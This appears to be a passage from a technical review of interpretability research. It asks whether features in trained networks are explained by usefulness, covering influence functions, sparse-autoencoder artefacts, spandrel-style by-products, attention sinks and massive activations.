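Influence functions are reliable for small changes to the training data but can be badly wrong about large ones. Suppose a network has one weight *w* and two training examples, with losses (*w* − 1)² and (*w* − 3)². Training settles at *w* = 2, where *H* is 4 and the slope of the second loss is −2. If *f* is just *w*, the influence of the second example is 2/4 = 0.5. Counting that example 10% more should move *w* to 2.05, which is close to the exact answer of 2.048. But for removing the example, the same formula gives *w* = 1.5, and the exact answer is 1.

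*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies this method to individual parts of a language model. For an induction head, *f* comes from the head's behaviour on artificial test sequences, and the calculation includes only that head's weights, such as those that produce its queries and keys. This ranks training examples by their influence on the head. The paper does the same for previous-token heads, and its preliminary experiments extend the method to features from sparse autoencoders.

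A ranking like this is a prediction, which researchers can check by changing the data and retraining. In one such check, Wang and Murfet ignored errors on the tokens most closely tied to induction heads and found that the heads barely formed.

Knowing which examples built a feature gives some evidence of why training favoured it. The formula implies that if an example has positive influence, some small change to the weights both strengthens the feature and lowers the loss on that example. This suggests that the feature helps with the example, but the same change may have other effects, and one of those could be lowering the loss instead. Ablating the feature and measuring the loss on its most influential examples would help to show whether the feature itself is responsible.

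The answer also depends on the checkpoint. Influence calculated while a feature is forming identifies the examples that build it, which may differ from the examples that maintain it later. A leftover would have examples that built it but few or none that maintain it. If the selective neurons in ResNet-50 are leftovers, ablating them in the first epoch should increase the loss on the images that produced them, and ablating them at the end of training should barely change that loss.

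The examples that activate a feature are not necessarily the ones that formed it. Sofroniew and colleagues found, in transcripts from Claude's reinforcement learning (a stage of post-training that rewards successful behaviour), that the "panicked" vector was active when software stopped responding in the middle of a task. This shows where the feature occurs during post-training, but not whether those tasks strengthened it, weakened it or left it unchanged. Researchers could find out whether the assistant's tasks now help explain why the feature exists by calculating the influence of both human-written texts and these transcripts on it, before and after post-training.

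## Features that usefulness does not explain

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared living things to St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Where two arches meet beneath a dome, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. Any dome built on round arches creates these spaces, although the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the mosaics.

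Gould and Lewontin accused many of their fellow biologists of splitting an organism into traits, assuming that natural selection had shaped each trait for a purpose, and then looking for the purpose. If one explanation failed, these biologists tried another, and they usually accepted any that seemed plausible. Gould and Lewontin didn't doubt natural selection, but they denied that a trait's present use shows why it exists. *Tyrannosaurus* presumably used its small front legs for something, but the legs may have become small as a side effect of the growth of its head and hind legs.

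It is just as easy to invent uses for features. Calendar arithmetic was a plausible use for the month circle, and apparently the wrong one. A feature can turn up without having been useful in at least four ways, and each calls for a different test:

- A by-product forms because something else was useful. Ablating it should leave the loss unchanged at every checkpoint, and changing the structure that produces it should make it disappear.
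- An accident of initialisation comes from the random starting weights. Networks trained from other starts should do equally well without it.
- A bias of the optimiser is a preference for one of several arrangements that work equally well. Using a different optimiser, with the same data and starting weights, should change the feature even between networks with the same loss.
- An artefact comes from the method that found it. The method should find similar "features" in a network that can't contain them, or different ones each time it runs.

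Leftover features fail the first test because they were once useful. Many cases are also mixed. In networks that learn group tasks, for example, the task explains why there are neurons for each frequency, but chance determines which frequency each neuron gets.

### Easy features take up more room

Usefulness can also explain why a feature is present without explaining its size. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features that mattered equally. In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to repeat a particular entry in the list, which is easy, and the other had to report whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which is hard. The trained networks got both right every time on new examples.

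The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|\phi - W_f f\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\phi\|^2}$$

Here φ is the list of activations with its mean subtracted, *f* is the feature's value, and *W*_f *f* is the best linear prediction of the activations from that value. The easy feature explained far more of the variation in the activations than the hard one did.

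For example, suppose the easy feature moves the activations 3 units either way along one direction, and the hard feature moves them 1 unit either way along another. The squares of these distances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance. The output layer can still read both features perfectly by putting a larger weight on the hard feature's direction.

The network also used the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activations along its direction, they could flip the network's answer about the sum without affecting the other answer, and this took a smaller push than flipping the answer for the easy feature. But a researcher who kept only the two strongest directions of variation would have missed the hard feature, since accuracy on it stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

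Learning order explains part of the gap, which narrowed but didn't close when the network was trained on the hard feature first. The rest seems to arise because there are many ways to work out whether a sum is odd, so a network may represent various combinations of the four inputs rather than only the answer. The gap vanished when the researchers both counted all those combinations and trained the hard feature first. Features present in 10% of examples also took up less room than equally difficult ones present in half. In transformers that gave the values of several features in sequence, the earlier features generally took up more room at the output.

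The bias doesn't always favour easy features. In one experiment, ResNet image classifiers represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour first. With the optimiser Adam and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the simple networks represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. These reversals are good evidence that the architecture and optimiser affect a feature's prominence, because the features' value to the task was the same throughout.

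A feature's prominence is therefore a poor guide to its function, though it may still be of some use. These tasks were artificial, and Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of an image classifier trained on real photographs in which simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem because their loss penalizes squared error, which rewards them for capturing whatever varies most. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

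The optimiser can also influence which of two useful features a network relies on. Li, Gai and Zhang (*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, 2026) studied networks that sort handwritten digits whose colour usually matches the right answer, but not always. The networks learned the colour quickly and the digit's shape later. Their theory predicts that computing each update from the whole dataset favours the shortcut, colour, while computing it from small random batches favours the feature that is always right. In their experiments, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. The proof assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, so it doesn't show how those parts arise.

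### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has no features that training made useful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on such networks anyway. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared each trained model with three randomised versions:

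- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained word embeddings.

A further control replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

A language model writes a description of what activates a feature, and the feature's score measures how well a language model can use that description to judge which highlighted examples are correct. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in smaller models.

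The noise control suggests why random networks do so well. Random weights still turn the same word into the same activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a "feature" that responds to that word. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token *v*. A feature that responds to only one token scores 0, and one that responds equally to four scores 1.39. In the trained models this number rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models it stayed low.

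The replies mostly accepted the result but disputed what it meant. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter called the result valid but partly a product of the scoring procedure. That seems right, since "responds to the word *file*" is the easiest kind of description to write and to check. The commenter also wasn't surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also included a random-weights control, and found that the random network's features made little sense, apart from single-token features. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders learn more from trained models than from random ones.

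Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, they kept each dictionary direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, this version scored close to an ordinary autoencoder on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), finding a known concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

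This control is less random than it sounds, because its features could still learn a good deal. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with any chosen target at right angles to that point. When the directions were completely fixed, the autoencoder reproduced only 58% of the variation, compared with 85% for an ordinary one, and was worse at editing facts. It still found concepts as well as the ordinary autoencoder did, which suggests that the concept-finding test is especially weak. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

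Both studies raise the standard of evidence, though neither shows that any particular feature is an artefact. A convincing description is now weak support by itself. Recurrence is a better test, as the random-weights control by Gerasimov and colleagues showed, but an autoencoder could still reliably find a feature that the network never uses.

### The same picture, drawn differently

A network can do its task perfectly and still have untidy internals. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the mutated versions they liked. The researchers trained the others to draw the same pictures using gradient descent.

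The two kinds of network drew almost identical pictures. But each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so one can view its output as a picture too. In the bred network that draws a skull, the neurons' pictures reflected the skull's symmetry and parts, and changing a single weight could open the mouth. In its trained counterpart, they showed a patchwork of fragments, and changing a weight tended to distort the skull in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled.

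Both networks draw the picture equally well, so the picture can't explain why only one is tidy. The difference must come from how the weights were found, which makes it look like a bias of the optimiser. But Picbreeder differs from gradient descent in several ways at once. Its visitors had no fixed target, and its networks grew as they evolved.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are similarly disordered, but experiments on a handful of pictures can't establish that. A network trained to draw one picture also has no new cases to generalise to. Networks that learn modular addition do have to generalise, and with gradient descent they learn orderly sines and cosines.

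### Why do models attend to the first token?

Language models direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. This token often only marks where the text begins. Researchers call a token that draws this much attention an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the first token in a typical prompt.

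One proposed function is to absorb attention that a head doesn't need. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Suppose a head attends to apostrophes, and none of the 1,000 positions contains one. If every position scores 0, the head averages information from all of them and adds the result, which is probably noise, to the current position. If the first position instead always scores 10, it gets 95.7% of the weight, and the head adds almost nothing as long as that position holds almost nothing to copy. When an apostrophe does appear and scores 14, it gets 98% of the weight, so the head copies mostly from the apostrophe's position.

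Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the first token, which has the smallest value vector (the information the head copies). *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also found that first tokens have unusually small keys and values. These tokens still attract attention because their keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the keys act as a constant bias.

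Barbero and colleagues emphasise a second function, protection against over-mixing. Each layer of attention blends information from different positions, and after many layers the positions can become too similar to tell apart. They limit how far a change at position *i* can affect position *j* by a sum over all the paths between them:

$$\Big\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\Big\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar\alpha^{(L)}\,\bar\alpha^{(L-1)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

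Here *v* is the state at a position, *L* is the number of layers, *C* is a constant, and each ᾱ is the attention along one step of a path, summed over heads. If a sink takes 80% of the attention, the weight on each step that avoids the sink falls to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. A path with four such steps then carries 1/625 as much weight.

One experiment changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model when the prompt had no beginning marker. But Gemma was trained with that marker, so removing it may overstate how much a model needs an attention sink.

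Barbero and colleagues' reason for looking for a function is close to the reasoning that Gould and Lewontin criticised. They argue that because sinks are widespread and nobody designed them, sinks "must provide an important mechanism for processing the context". But a by-product, such as a spandrel, can be widespread too. Barbero and colleagues also derived predictions, and found the stronger sinks they expected in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. The first function may predict this as well, if larger models have more specialised heads that are idle more of the time. A one-layer network would separate the two explanations better, because it mixes information only once and over-mixing could hardly explain a sink there.

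*BOS Summary* (2026) reviews work by other researchers, who argue that the sink carries global information that affects what the model writes.

None of these functions explains why the *first* token gets the role. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points to the rule that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. This makes the first token a natural anchor, because every position can attend to it and it can attend only to itself.

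### Changing attention and retraining

If heads need a way to do nothing, a model with a built-in way should stop using the first token. The simplest addition is an imaginary position with nothing in it:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{l\le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the score of position *j* and *b* is the score of the imaginary position. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports this experiment in models with 124 million weights. The first token's share of the attention on real positions fell to 0.5%, and the attention moved to the imaginary position. This is strong evidence that models use the first token to abstain. The addition also improved the loss less at 124 million weights than at 10 million, even though it absorbed more attention. The paper suggests that larger models without the addition have become good at imitating it.

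Another approach is a gate, which can suppress a head's output after attention by multiplying it by numbers between 0 and 1. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes a gate that reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and made training more stable, but in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, models with only a gate kept their sinks. The type of gate may matter, since the large reduction came from the most effective type, which has separate settings for each head and each element of its output.

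However, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that standard attention requires sinks for tasks in which a network should act only when a trigger appears, as the apostrophe head does. This is compatible with the retraining results because the imaginary position and the gate both change standard attention. A head may need to abstain even if attending to the first token is only one way to do so. We can't tell from these experiments whether less mixing is a further benefit, because a head that abstains also mixes less.

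Sink tokens also usually have a few activations that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them, they persist through the middle of the network, and late blocks cancel them with equally large values of the opposite sign.

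Before each block, the model rescales a token's activations to a standard total size. If a token has 4,096 activations of about 1 and two of them are raised to 1,000, rescaling leaves those two at about 45 and the others at about 0.05, which nearly erases whatever else the token represented. The next block therefore receives nearly the same input from every token with the same two spikes. Sun and colleagues describe the result as an implicit parameter, a constant that the model creates and can use to make attention sinks.

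They also found that changing the rescaling step can suppress massive activations while leaving sinks in place, and that suppressing either one needn't make the model worse at predicting text. They conclude that the two occur together because of how engineers build transformers, not because the function requires it. But as with the selective neurons in ResNet-50, a retrained model may have found a substitute. Researchers would also have to show that massive activations never helped an ordinary model during training to establish that they are by-products in the strict sense.

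### How massive activations produce false features

Massive activations also cause a particularly misleading artefact. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that one direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of ten language models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an autoencoder could therefore reproduce 99.96% of the total variation and still miss a third of the variation outside that direction.

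When each autoencoder's features were ranked by how much ablating them damaged the model's predictions, the top features were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second autoencoder with a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

For example, suppose the autoencoder has to reproduce the point (100, 0). It could use one feature in the direction (1, 0) with strength 100, or two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each with strength 71. The second coordinates of the two features cancel, so the result is the same. If a researcher removes the second feature, the reconstruction becomes about (50, 50). This large error comes from breaking the cancellation, not from removing something that the model uses as a unit.

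Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction. This did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. In GPT-2, they also penalized the features' total strength, which in the small example is 100 for one feature and about 141 for two. With the penalty, the share of top-50 features that recurred in another autoencoder rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

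Setting the dominant direction aside before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards also avoids the problem. With this change, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Only 44% to 68% recurred across whole dictionaries, however, so massive activations explain little of the general disagreement that Paulo and Belrose reported. These results are consistent with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features matter less on average. Delisle and Tan found the same tendency, though weak, across all features, and found the reverse only at the very top of the ranking.

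Ablating a feature can have a large effect even if the feature's direction comes from an autoencoder's random initialization. Ablation results are therefore much more convincing if another autoencoder finds the same feature.

### By-products still have causes

A defender of functional explanation can accept these results and reply that training also explains by-products, just as arches explain spandrels even though spandrels don't hold anything up. If massive activations turn out to be by-products, the explanation will refer to the sinks that training favoured and to the rescaling step, but not to any benefit from the massive activations themselves.

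A feature that isn't useful itself can be explained as a by-product, as Gould and Lewontin explained spandrels. But this explanation gives up the inference from a feature's presence to its usefulness, which is what made functional explanation attractive. Someone who finds a feature can no longer assume that removing it will hurt performance, or that another network with the same task will have it. If engineers change the architecture in a way that removes the source of a by-product, the by-product should disappear too, even if the task stays the same.

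Everything in a trained network results from its starting weights and updates, so the reply "training explains it" is true of every feature. The reply is informative only if it specifies a particular pressure and includes a prediction of what would happen without that pressure.

The defender must concede more in the other cases. When the optimiser prefers one of two equally good arrangements, training explains the result but the task doesn't. When a feature is an accident of initialisation, the starting weights explain why one network has it and another doesn't, and training explains at most why it survived. Artefacts fit the defender's claim least. GPT-2's training explains why one direction dominates its activations, but an autoencoder's own objective and random start determine the features it divides that direction into.
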